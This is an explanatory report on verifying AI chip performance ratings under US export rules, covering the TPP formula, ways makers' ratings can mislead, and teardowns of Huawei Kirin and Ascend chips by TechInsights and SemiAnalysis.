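# Teardowns and Independent Benchmarks for Verifying AI Chip Performance

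## How an AI chip's compute rating is defined and how it can mislead

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplication and addition repeated many trillions of times a second. Its published speed usually comes from the company that designed it. Governments have begun to write such speeds into law. The United States uses them to decide which chips need an export licence, and proposed treaties to limit AI would use them to add up each country's computing power.

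Outsiders can check a chip's published compute rating in two ways. In a teardown, engineers open the device and its chips to identify parts, measure features and map circuits. In a benchmark, they run test programs on the intact chip and time them. What either method can confirm or refute depends on what the rating counts.

### Dies, matrix units and number formats

A die is a single piece of silicon carrying circuits. The package a customer buys may hold one or more processor dies, and in AI products it usually also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Most of the useful arithmetic happens in the processor's matrix units, which multiply and add whole blocks of numbers. Nvidia calls these units tensor cores, and Huawei calls them cube units. General-purpose circuits are too slow for this work. For example,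 Texas Instruments (2023) says a signal processor alone is insufficient for most deep-learning vision models, so its small processor for smart cameras pairs one with a matrix-multiply accelerator.

A matrix unit repeats an operation called the multiply-accumulate. It multiplies two numbers, A and B, and adds the product to a running total C, which gives D = A × B + C. The running total is held in a register called the accumulator. Qualcomm (2024), explaining the jargon to buyers of its own chips, places this operation at the core of AI workloads. The industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A rating of 300 trillion operations per second (300 TOPS, or 300 teraflops if the numbers are floating-point) therefore means 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.

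A chip's compute rating depends on the number format, which is how the chip encodes numbers. An 8-bit number has half as many binary digits as a 16-bit number. The shorter number is less precise, but its circuits are smaller and twice as many numbers fit through the same wires, so halving the length usually about doubles the speed. A chip therefore has a separate rating for each format, and anyone comparing chips has to choose which format to use. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update (2023)*, which charts the peak speed of AI processors against their power consumption, usually plots the 8-bit integer or the 16-bit result, because most chips run finished models fastest in those formats. Its figures come from research papers, the trade press and company benchmarks, so a comparison by outsiders can still rest on the makers' own numbers.

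### The US formula

US export law folds the formats into one score, total processing performance (TPP). The score appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that administers these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restates the definition unchanged:

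TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 in the formula converts multiply-accumulates into operations, following the data-sheet convention of counting each one as two operations. The speed is the theoretical peak. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a unit that multiplies an 8-bit number by a 16-bit one counts as 16-bit. The width of the accumulator does not affect the score. The chip's total is the sum of the scores of all the processing units on the integrated circuit. If the chip supports several formats that give different totals, its rating is the highest of them.

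Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because it is working with numbers half as long. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates this with a score of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or with 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, shows the same thing with real figures. Its 16-bit speed is about 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its 8-bit speed is about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (The 2 in the formula has already gone into these speeds, because they count operations. Someone who applied it again would get 31,664.)

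Using a chip's speed on sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero, can also inflate its rating. Some chips can skip part of the work on these matrices, and makers often quote the resulting speed. If half the entries are zero and the hardware skips all of them, the nominal speed doubles. The H200's 16-bit figure then becomes 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as its 8-bit figure for dense matrices, and a reader who misses the footnote cannot tell the two apart. The US technical notes require the dense figure for chips that handle both kinds of matrix. This determines whether the H200 falls below the limit of 21,000 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule that opened some sales to China to case-by-case review. The chip's dense score is 15,832, while a sparse score would be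 far above the limit.

The law also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface, but excludes memory dies and logic dies from older, planar processes. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an applicable die area of 800 square millimetres has a performance density of 5; with 500 square millimetres, it would have a density of 8. A teardown is a good way to check the applicable die area, since anyone who has opened the package can measure the dies and use an electron microscope to see the shape of their transistors.

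TPP is a convention, and such conventions have gone out of date before. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group abandoned an older US measure, composite theoretical performance, because it had not kept up with advances in computer architecture and rated machines built from cheap, widely available microprocessors as equal to special-order high-performance ones. TPP could become outdated too if designers find a way to make AI fast with fewer dense multiply-accumulates.

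The rating also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. Texas Instruments (2022) told its customers that the time a model takes to run depends on how efficiently the whole system uses its rated operations. Matrix units sit idle when data arrives too slowly, which is why the 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a think-tank memo, treats the two limits together as a proxy for the ability to train advanced AI. A chip can therefore run real models slowly even when its maker's rating is truthful, so a slow result on a large model is weak evidence that the peak rating is false.

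### How far the score rests on the maker's word

The US technical notes contain two instructions about speed. The first is to calculate it at the maximum theoretically possible. The next sentence supplies a shortcut: the rate is "assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its manual or brochure. (The printed text has "annual" for "manual", apparently a misprint, in both the 2023 and the 2025 versions.)

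For most of the history of computing, it was safe to assume that a company's highest claim was likely to be at or above what its hardware does, because companies advertise the best number they can defend. An export limit gives some of them the opposite incentive. A company that could not sell its chip at a score of 5,000 has good reason to advertise 4,700, and the technical notes contain no procedure for claims that are too low. The notes' first instruction, to use the theoretical maximum, arguably still binds such a company, but it has no force until someone establishes that maximum without the company's help.

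The licensing paperwork does little to close the gap. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked for updates in August 2026, applicants for AI chip licences must submit the total TPP of each item, but the government only encourages them to include information supporting the calculation. The January 2026 rule is an exception because it adds a laboratory test. AMD (2026), in a sheet of export metrics for its EPYC server processors, warns that the information may contain inaccuracies and omissions, and that changes such as firmware upgrades may make it wrong. EPYC processors are not AI accelerators, and the warning is standard legal boilerplate, so it is no sign that AMD's numbers are bad. Still, customers and regulators who use the sheet are relying on figures that AMD declines to guarantee.

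Contract factories and packaging companies face stricter rules because they handle chips that other firms designed. Under the 2025 text, they must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip until they can show otherwise. One way to show it is a data sheet, or another attestation of TPP and performance density, from a designer that the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved or that meets its criteria for authorisation. The Bureau does not accept an assurance from the end user, but this route still relies on the designer's word for the chip's performance.

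### Five ways to mislead

The simplest way a rating can mislead is by overstating the chip's speed. A maker may do this to win customers or investors, or to impress a government that wants a domestic industry. Milder versions include quoting a sparse speed as if it were dense, or a clock speed that the chip can hold only briefly. Overstatement does little to undermine an export limit, since it makes the chip look more restricted than it should be. It distorts estimates of national computing power more, because they come out too high.

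A chip's declared rating, which is the figure its maker publishes or reports to a regulator, can also be too low. An understated rating can place a chip under a limit that its actual performance exceeds. Ordinary buyers have little reason to look for this, because they are getting a faster chip than they paid for.

A company can also understate a chip's score without publishing a false number, by leaving out the format that scores highest. Suppose a company reports only that its chip does 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The chip's score appears to be 4,000. If the chip also does 700 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its real score is 5,600, because the highest result counts. Checking the 16-bit claim would not reveal the omission, so the tester also has to look for undocumented formats.

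Ratings are harder to judge when a chip has disabled units, which are circuits on the die that are switched off or slowed in the product as sold. Makers have honest reasons to disable units. They can still sell a die with one faulty matrix unit by turning that unit off, and they can use one design for products at several prices. The declared rating may then be accurate for the product but understate what the silicon could do. Whether this counts as deception depends mostly on whether anyone can re-enable the units. If the maker has physically cut the connection, the lower rating is probably permanent, but a later update might restore units that were disabled in software. The US technical notes don't mention disabled units, and the phrase "maximum value theoretically possible" could be read as including or excluding them.

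Finally, a company may lie about who made the chip. The TPP formula doesn't take the maker into account, so a chip's stated speed can be accurate even if its stated origin is false. But the maker's identity determines which export rules the factory had to follow and whose attestation a packaging company may accept. It also affects how many more such chips a country can produce. A chip from a domestic production line and an equally fast one from a foreign factory that should never have supplied it get the same score, but an analyst would draw very different conclusions from them about the country's future supply.

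### The least a chip can do, and the most

A benchmark gives a lower bound on a chip's performance. If a chip completes 240 trillion 16-bit operations in a second, its TPP is at least 240 × 16 = 3,840, even if its maker advertises less. The chip may be capable of more, because the test program may be inefficient, the memory may be slow, or the chip may have throttled itself to stay cool. A maker who wanted to hide a chip's speed could also write software that keeps the chip from reaching it. The bound holds only if the chip really did the work, so a careful tester checks that the answers are right and uses input numbers that leave no zeros to skip.

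An analyst can also estimate the rating by counting circuits. Suppose a teardown finds 100 matrix units on a die, and the analyst has reason to think that each can do 1,000 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. At an assumed clock speed of 1.5 billion cycles per second, the units can do 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. In *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, the developer tzakharko does a similar but smaller calculation for a real chip. Each partition of a core in Apple's graphics processor has 32 multiply-accumulate units for 32-bit numbers. Each unit does two operations per cycle, a multiply and an add, so a partition can do 64 and a core's four partitions can do 256. The developer calls this a theoretical maximum because it assumes that every unit is busy in every cycle.

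The estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. If the imaginary chip ran at 1.8 billion cycles per second, for example, it would score 5,760. A photograph of the die does not show the clock speed, and it may not show how much one matrix unit does per cycle, or in which formats. The estimate is therefore not strictly an upper bound unless the analyst has assumed the highest clock speed and the most capable matrix unit that the process and the area would allow.

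The Bureau of Industry and Security has adopted similar reasoning for contract factories. A factory can also overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It may estimate the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors per square millimetre that the manufacturing process can achieve. The Bureau acknowledges that the result may be far above the true count, but accepts it because a chip that passes on an inflated count would also pass on the real one. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres is counted as having 25 billion transistors and passes. A die of 400 square millimetres is counted as having 40 billion and fails, although it might hold only 28 billion. In such cases the factory may use the chip's layout file to get a closer figure.

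Each method can therefore settle only some disputes. If the limit is 4,800 and the maker declares 4,000, a sound benchmark that reaches 5,000 proves the chip is over the limit. A result of 3,900 proves very little, since better software might get more out of the same chip. An estimate based on counting the chip's units shows that it is under the limit if the figure stays at 4,400 even on generous assumptions. An estimate of 6,000 leaves the matter open, because some units may be off or the clock may be slower than assumed. If the maker is suspected of exaggerating, a benchmark that reaches the advertised speed can confirm the claim. A generous estimate from the count can refute the claim if it still falls short, but a poor benchmark score alone can't.

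Using both the calculated and measured scores narrows the range, and the gap between them is sometimes informative too. The imaginary chip has 100 matrix units, a calculated score of 4,800 and a measured score of 3,840. The gap could mean that 20 of the units are disabled and the other 80 run at full speed, or that all 100 run at 80 per cent efficiency. A microbenchmark, a small program that isolates one hardware function, can help to tell the two apart by timing a single unit and then adding others until the speed stops rising.

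Neither bound helps identify who made the chip, so investigators look at the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology), which they can recognise from the dimensions of features on the die.

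## Huawei's Kirin phone processors: finding out who made a chip

The best-documented attempts to identify a chip's maker concern phones. The Chinese electronics company Huawei designs its Kirin phone processors through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and other companies manufacture them. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, made the most advanced ones until September 2020, when US export rules stopped it. For most of the next three years, Huawei's flagship phones used Qualcomm processors that worked only on 4G networks.

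At the end of August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000s. The Express Tribune reported that the advertised specifications gave no information about the chip's power, and neither Huawei nor SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, immediately replied to Reuters. Either SMIC could now make chips that US controls were meant to stop it from making, or Huawei was using old stock from TSMC.

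Phone processors are much too slow to approach the US limits on AI chips. But HiSilicon also designs Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, and a phone is often where outsiders can first find a new SMIC process.

### From the shop to the electron microscope

Much of the public evidence about these chips comes from two commercial laboratories. TechInsights, in Ottawa, has spent decades taking electronics apart for clients. SemiAnalysis, a younger research firm, has built a laboratory in Oregon. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) presented that laboratory's first public results. Both laboratories follow roughly the same procedure.

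A teardown starts with buying the product. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, TechInsights' vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, recounts that a Mate 60 Pro reached Ottawa less than a week after it became available in China. Buying at retail means the maker can't choose the sample.

The engineers then read the lettering on the package, which usually includes a part number and often a date. Next they can X-ray the package without damaging it. X-rays pass through the plastic, so the image shows how many dies are inside and how they are stacked. Computed tomography combines X-ray images from many angles, which lets engineers estimate the size of a die before uncovering it.

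To reach the silicon, engineers unsolder the package from the circuit board and strip off the epoxy around the die. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online narrative of the Mate 60 Pro teardown, describes them removing the epoxy with fuming nitric acid. The die is a thin rectangle about a centimetre across. Its transistors lie on one face under layers of metal wiring (14 in Huawei's Kirin 9030), which the engineers polish or etch away. An optical microscope then shows the processor cores, caches and other blocks as patches of different texture, and the engineers can measure the area of each.

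Optical microscopes can't resolve the narrowest wires in the Kirin 9030, which are a little over 20 nanometres wide, because visible light has a wavelength of several hundred nanometres. The engineers use electron microscopes for these. A scanning electron microscope images a surface. A transmission electron microscope sends electrons through the sample, so the engineers first have to cut a sliver from the chip and thin it to a few hundred nanometres or less.

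The slices are cross-sections, which show the transistors from the side. Current in a modern transistor runs through fins, thin walls of silicon that stand up from the surface, and a gate lies across the fins and switches the current on and off. Engineers cut one slice to expose the fins and another, at right angles, to expose the gates. Four measurements matter most:

- **Gate pitch** is the distance from one gate to the same point on the next.
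- **Fin pitch** is the same distance for fins.
- **Metal pitch** is the same distance for the wires in one layer. The minimum metal pitch is the tightest in the chip.
- **Cell height** is the height of the rows in which designers place standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which they build logic.

These dimensions can identify a process because the factory sets them. A designer decides how many cores to include and where they go, but has to draw them all on the grid the process allows, so the dimensions are much the same across the die and in other customers' chips made with the same process. The name of a process is less helpful, because "7 nanometre" is a label for a generation and nothing on the chip has to measure 7 nanometres.

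### The Kirin 9000s and its misleading date stamp

TechInsights announced its first findings after about a day of examining the phone. The Kirin 9000s die measured 107 square millimetres, compared with 105 for the Kirin 9000, a 5-nanometre chip that TSMC made for Huawei in 2020. If both dies were square, their sides would differ by about a tenth of a millimetre, which is easy to measure, so this was probably not the old die in a new package. But the area couldn't show who made the die, because TSMC might have produced a slightly revised version. It couldn't show the process either, because designers can compensate for a coarser process by leaving out parts of the design. Ahmad and Wagner point out that the Kirin 9000 had three cores for neural-network work and that its first SMIC-made successors had two, probably to save area.

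The package markings seemed to suggest that the Kirin 9000s was old stock. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes that the code in its title resembles those in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021 with Kirin 9000 processors. The package was also marked 2035, which as a date code would mean the 35th week of 2020. PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm* describes a theory, based on this marking, from the X user @RGcloudS that the 9000s was a relabelled Kirin 9000. He estimated that Huawei could have stockpiled 142 million chips. He also argued that SMIC, with a yield (the share of dies that work) under 20 per cent, could not supply chips for 40 million phones.

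Few outsiders could check the stockpile or the yield, but TechInsights could measure the chip's dimensions. Its engineers found features finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process and coarser than those they had seen in 5-nanometre chips. They then measured the pitches of the gates, fins and lower metal layers, and concluded that the chip belonged to the 7-nanometre generation. A relabelled Kirin 9000 would have had the dimensions of a 5-nanometre chip, because changing the label on a package doesn't change the transistors inside.

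The date stamp has since lost most of its value as evidence. Huawei showed its Kirin 9050 Pro publicly in autumn 2026, and according to the Russian report *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026), the top of that chip also reads "HiSilicon" and "2035". The 9050 Pro has a stacked construction that Huawei had never sold before, so the digits can hardly be its production date.

Showing that the 9000s was not a 5-nanometre chip was not enough to show that SMIC had made it, because TSMC also has a 7-nanometre process, N7. Heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions that SMIC's N+2 process is said to be a close copy of N7. TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC based on "various identifying features on the die", which its free summary does not describe. It could compare those features with an earlier SMIC process, N+1, which it had found in a Bitcoin-mining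 machine in July 2022. Readers without a subscription therefore had better evidence that the chip was not relabelled TSMC stock than that SMIC had made it.

Later chips were easier to identify because TechInsights could compare them with the 9000s. According to Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process*, TechInsights found the same minimum features and wiring layers in the Kirin 9020, although its die was 15 per cent larger than that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9010. TechInsights also found that the Kirin X90, a folding-laptop processor rumoured to use a 5-nanometre process, was made with N+2.

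### The laptop chip that did come from TSMC

A few months after the Mate 60 Pro came out, some observers thought SMIC had made another technical advance because Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop had a 5-nanometre processor, the Kirin 9006C. In early January, the Taipei Times (2024) carried Bloomberg's report that TechInsights had taken the laptop apart and found that TSMC had made the chip.

TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* states the conclusion "with high confidence" for two reasons. The package resembled the Kirin 9000's and dated from the 35th week of 2020, and the die had the same wiring stack and process node as the Kirin 9000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* adds that the critical dimensions matched TSMC's N5 process and that TechInsights considered the two dies identical.

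TechInsights had a stronger basis for identifying the maker here than with the 9000s, because it already had measurements of a Kirin 9000 from TSMC. Its engineers compared one die with another instead of working out an unknown maker by elimination. TechInsights later used physical inspection to find TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and other researchers have gone further by comparing whole layouts with design files.

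Tom's Hardware gives the marking on the 2020 chip as Hi36A0 GFCV101 and the one on the laptop chip as Hi36A0C GFCV101, while the SMIC-made 9000s has GFCV120. The last three digits distinguished the TSMC dies from the SMIC die, but an outsider could not have known in advance what they meant.

The packaging date is the weakest part of the case. The laptop chip's marking ends in "2035-CN", and TechInsights does not explain publicly how it arrived at week 35. If it read the date off the package, it relied on digits that also appear on the 9000s and the 9050 Pro. The week matters because it fell in late August 2020, about two weeks before TSMC lost the legal right to supply Huawei. But the attribution to TSMC does not depend on the packaging date, because TSMC could have made the die before the deadline and someone else could have packaged it later, perhaps in China, as Tom's Hardware infers from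 the letters CN.

### Two laboratories and the Kirin 9030

The Kirin 9030 arrived in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in late 2025. Observers guessed that it was made on a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, identified a new SMIC process, N+3, which it describes as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights judged N+3 significantly less scaled than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. The free summary includes no measured dimensions.

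Six months later, SemiAnalysis published its own teardown, which included measurements. For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner also took apart the Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones from the Taiwanese firm MediaTek, made by TSMC on its N6 process. N6 and N+3 are both refinements of 7-nanometre processes. The Helio G99 is about 29 square millimetres and the Kirin 9030 about 140, but a chip's size makes little difference to the pitches of its process. Using a chip of known origin also helps with measurement error, because a microscope that reads slightly high will do so for both chips.

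The table gives their values in nanometres. The starred figures are calculated from percentage changes or ratios that they report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63* | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 | 34 |
| Pitch of lowest metal layer | 40* | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Pitch of next metal layer | 42* | 38 | 57* |

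An analyst could not tell N+3 from N6 by gate pitch alone, but their metal layers clearly differ. N+3 has three wires in the second-lowest metal layer for every two gates, while N6 has one for each gate. Ahmad and Wagner also found that SMIC places the electrical contact directly on top of the active part of the gate, which TSMC does not do in N6. These design choices are harder to attribute to measurement error than a difference of a few nanometres. The table also helps fill the gap in the public evidence on the 9000s, since N+2 has a looser gate pitch and taller cells than the TSMC chip. That comparison is incomplete, because TSMC also offers a larger cell for faster circuits, which the Helio G99 core does not use.

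Ahmad and Wagner warn that they measured the fins from "a handful of cuts" and that readers should treat the absolute numbers as approximate. Their comparison chip gives some idea of the error. They measured its fin pitch as 34 nanometres, while the usual figure for TSMC's related process is 33. In one metal layer they measured a pitch of about 43 nanometres but took the true pitch to be about 40, and they blame sparse wiring at the spot they sampled. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between 38 and 57 nanometres, but smaller gaps are less reliable.

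This affects their finding that N+3 is denser than N6, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million. They calculated these densities from the size of two typical cells rather than by counting transistors. Cell size depends on gate pitch and cell height, and the gate pitches are equal, so the whole 5 per cent lead comes from a 12-nanometre difference in cell height. They found the same cell height, 228 nanometres, in all three kinds of processor core on the Kirin, which supports the N+3 figure. But their N6 value comes from one kind of core in one chip, so it is safer to say that N+3 is about as dense as N6.

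Analysts can also cut a chip in the wrong place. While looking for logic in the graphics processor, Ahmad and Wagner found rows with three fins for one type of transistor and five for the other, which at first looked like an unusual logic cell. They then used energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies chemical elements from the X-rays they give off under an electron beam, and found that they had cut through the memory beside the graphics logic. An analyst who missed this might have concluded that SMIC had a type of logic cell that it does not have.

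Comparing a single dimension across companies can also mislead. The tightest wires in the Kirin 9030 are spaced at 32.5 nanometres, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop processors. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their headline and then call it cherry-picked, because N+3 as a whole is 38 per cent less dense than the densest version of Intel's process.

Cross-sections do not directly show which machines SMIC used. SMIC is widely believed to lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which TSMC uses to print its finest layers, because the Dutch manufacturer cannot sell the machines to China. The wires at 32.5 nanometres are consistent with quadruple patterning, in which the factory uses older equipment to turn each printed line into four. But Ahmad and Wagner say that they can tell double from quadruple patterning but cannot determine the wavelength of the light.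 The claim that SMIC managed without EUV therefore rests partly on knowledge of the equipment trade.

The two laboratories agree on the process and place it roughly between N+2 and 5 nanometres. Their agreement is useful corroboration, but it is weaker than two blind tests would be, because SemiAnalysis started from a name and a conclusion that TechInsights had already published. SemiAnalysis also used die photographs by an independent analyst, Kurnal, for the older chip in its comparisons. Without the TechInsights measurements, a reader can't check whether the laboratories found the same pitches or only chose the same label.

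Journalists also had to guess at the missing numbers. In December 2025 Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* took TechInsights' description of N+3 as a "scaled extension" of N+2 to mean that fin pitch and gate pitch had not changed meaningfully. Ahmad and Wagner later found that gate pitch had shrunk by 9.5 per cent, as had cell height. TechInsights itself first called N+3 significantly less scaled than 5 nanometres, but a week later its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching that class.

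### The memory in the same package

A teardown can also trace parts that Huawei did not design. The Kirin 9030 sits beneath a package of ordinary phone memory. In the 12-gigabyte version, Ahmad and Wagner found eight memory dies made by Samsung. They identified the part number and a manufacturing generation that Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022, so they regard the memory as current rather than leftover stock.

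SemiAnalysis found Samsung memory in some of the 16-gigabyte phones it opened and memory from CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, in others. One CXMT package dated from the 45th week of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated the size of its dies by X-ray tomography, and the result was consistent with the known density of CXMT's current process. A laboratory that bought only one of these phones could have found either company's memory. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) calls the device "fully manufactured in China". That may refer only to the processor and its packaging, but it would be wrong for the Samsung memory in some of the phones SemiAnalysis opened.

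Huawei had used foreign memory before. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone* lists both working memory and storage from SK Hynix, another South Korean firm. It also lists several parts whose makers TechInsights could not identify, though it believed most were Chinese brands.

### Who pays for the evidence

Neither laboratory is a public body. TechInsights sells subscriptions to its reports and also helps patent owners find their inventions in other companies' products. Bloomberg News had it examine the Mate 60 Pro and the Qingyun laptop. Ahmad and Wagner say that private-equity investors own TechInsights and are selling it, and that the company has underinvested in equipment. They work for a competitor that announced its own teardown service in the same article, so their criticisms need independent confirmation.

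SemiAnalysis says it has no outside investors and earns more than TechInsights. SemiAnalysis sells research and custom teardowns, mostly of data-centre hardware, and the Kirin report repeatedly advertises the custom teardowns. Commercial pressure can make a laboratory more careful, because a false attribution would damage its reputation, but it can also favour a dramatic finding about a Chinese breakthrough, which is good publicity.

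SemiAnalysis makes more of its evidence public than TechInsights does. It published its main dimensions and many of its micrographs free, and charges for its analysis of materials, process steps and packaging. TechInsights publishes its conclusions free, and occasionally a figure such as die area. Only registered users or subscribers can see the rest, including a spreadsheet that, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, lists the hundreds of steps needed to make the chip. A government can buy these reports, but most outside researchers have to take the conclusions on trust or wait for someone else to repeat the work.

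Access to samples could become a problem too. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. TechInsights still had a Mate 80 to examine within weeks. Phones are easy to buy and carry abroad, but an AI accelerator that Huawei sells only to Chinese data centres would be much harder to get.

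### What a view from above misses

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026. It was the first commercial chip to use what the company calls LogicFolding, in which designers split most of the processor's blocks between two bonded dies. TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* noted that Huawei did not name the process node.

Kurnal published photographs of both dies at the end of the month. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives their dimensions as 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, or about 120.65 square millimetres each. Together they have just over 241 square millimetres of silicon, about 70 per cent more than the Kirin 9030's roughly 140, although the chip is smaller than the Kirin 9030 when seen from above.

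The two dies lie face to face, with their circuits in the middle of the stack between two thick layers of silicon, so a photograph of the unopened stack would miss nearly everything of interest. Photographing the circuits requires separating the dies, and seeing how the dies join requires slicing through the stack. Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel, had a laboratory slice one. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the cross-section shows copper pads bonded directly to copper pads. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die. Together with the clearance around them, these connections take up about 8 per cent of that die's usable area.

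Bùi says SMIC used N+3 for the computing die and N+2 for the other, but notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. IT之家 attributes the same reading to a social-media analyst who worked from Kurnal's photographs. The evidence is much weaker than for the Kirin 9030, because nobody has yet published pitches for the two dies. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, from October 2026, says that a full understanding still needs an independent die analysis, perhaps from TechInsights or SemiAnalysis.

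Stacking also makes density figures hard to compare. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei divides by the footprint of the package, so a second layer adds transistors without adding area. Dividing by the area of both dies reduces the 238 million to 119 million, less than the 155 million Huawei claims for the older chip. The 155 million is also well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for the older chip's process, so Huawei's method of counting must differ in other ways too.

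The US performance-density formula is similarly hard to apply, because it counts the area of logic dies but not memory dies. The lower die of the 9050 Pro is mostly cache memory, but Tom's Hardware reports that it also contains clock circuits and the interfaces for the camera, display and storage. Regulators could reasonably class it as either logic or memory. An AI chip built the same way, with a TPP of 6,000 and two dies of 600 square millimetres each, would have a performance density of 10 if only the upper die counted and 5 if both did, so its maker would have good reason to call the lower die logic. Huawei has published plans to use LogicFolding in an AI accelerator, the Ascend 990, around 2030.

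## Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C: foreign dies in domestic AI accelerators

TechInsights opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators and found processor dies made by TSMC in both. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

### The 910B and the order from Sophgo

On 9 October 2024, TechInsights published its die analysis of an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for training AI models, according to Asia Times. The card's processor was the Ascend 910B, which The Japan Times (2024) described as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company. TSMC made one of the several dies in the 910B's package.

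Accounts differ on how TSMC and the US government found out. Reuters' *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei’s 910B* (2024) says TSMC went to the government after receiving an order for a chip similar to the 910B. Both could be true, since TSMC may have searched its order book after hearing from TechInsights. The sequence matters for judging the safeguards. TSMC's own screening worked, though late, if the suspicious order came first. Otherwise, an outside laboratory's teardown caught something TSMC had missed while making the chips.

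A teardown can identify the factory that made a die, but not normally the customer who ordered it. TSMC's customer turned out to be Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. According to TechSpot, Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC as its own order. Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei.

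No one has publicly explained how this match was made. TSMC could easily have compared TechInsights' photographs with its own layouts, since a foundry needs the layout of every die it manufactures. An outsider with the photographs but no layout could have identified only the factory and its process, which TrendForce reports as TSMC's 7-nanometre generation.

The attribution of the 910B to TSMC is still firmer than the attribution of the Kirin 9000s to SMIC. TechInsights kept most of its evidence for paying clients in both cases, but with the 910B, other parties who could check the finding acted on it even though doing so had downsides for them. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on a trade blacklist, as Verdict reports.

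### What followed for TSMC

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nanometres or below to China if customers could use them for AI. By the following April it was considering a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). The law caps such fines at twice the value of the offending transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million of unlawful sales. It would also be far larger than the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of shipments to Huawei.

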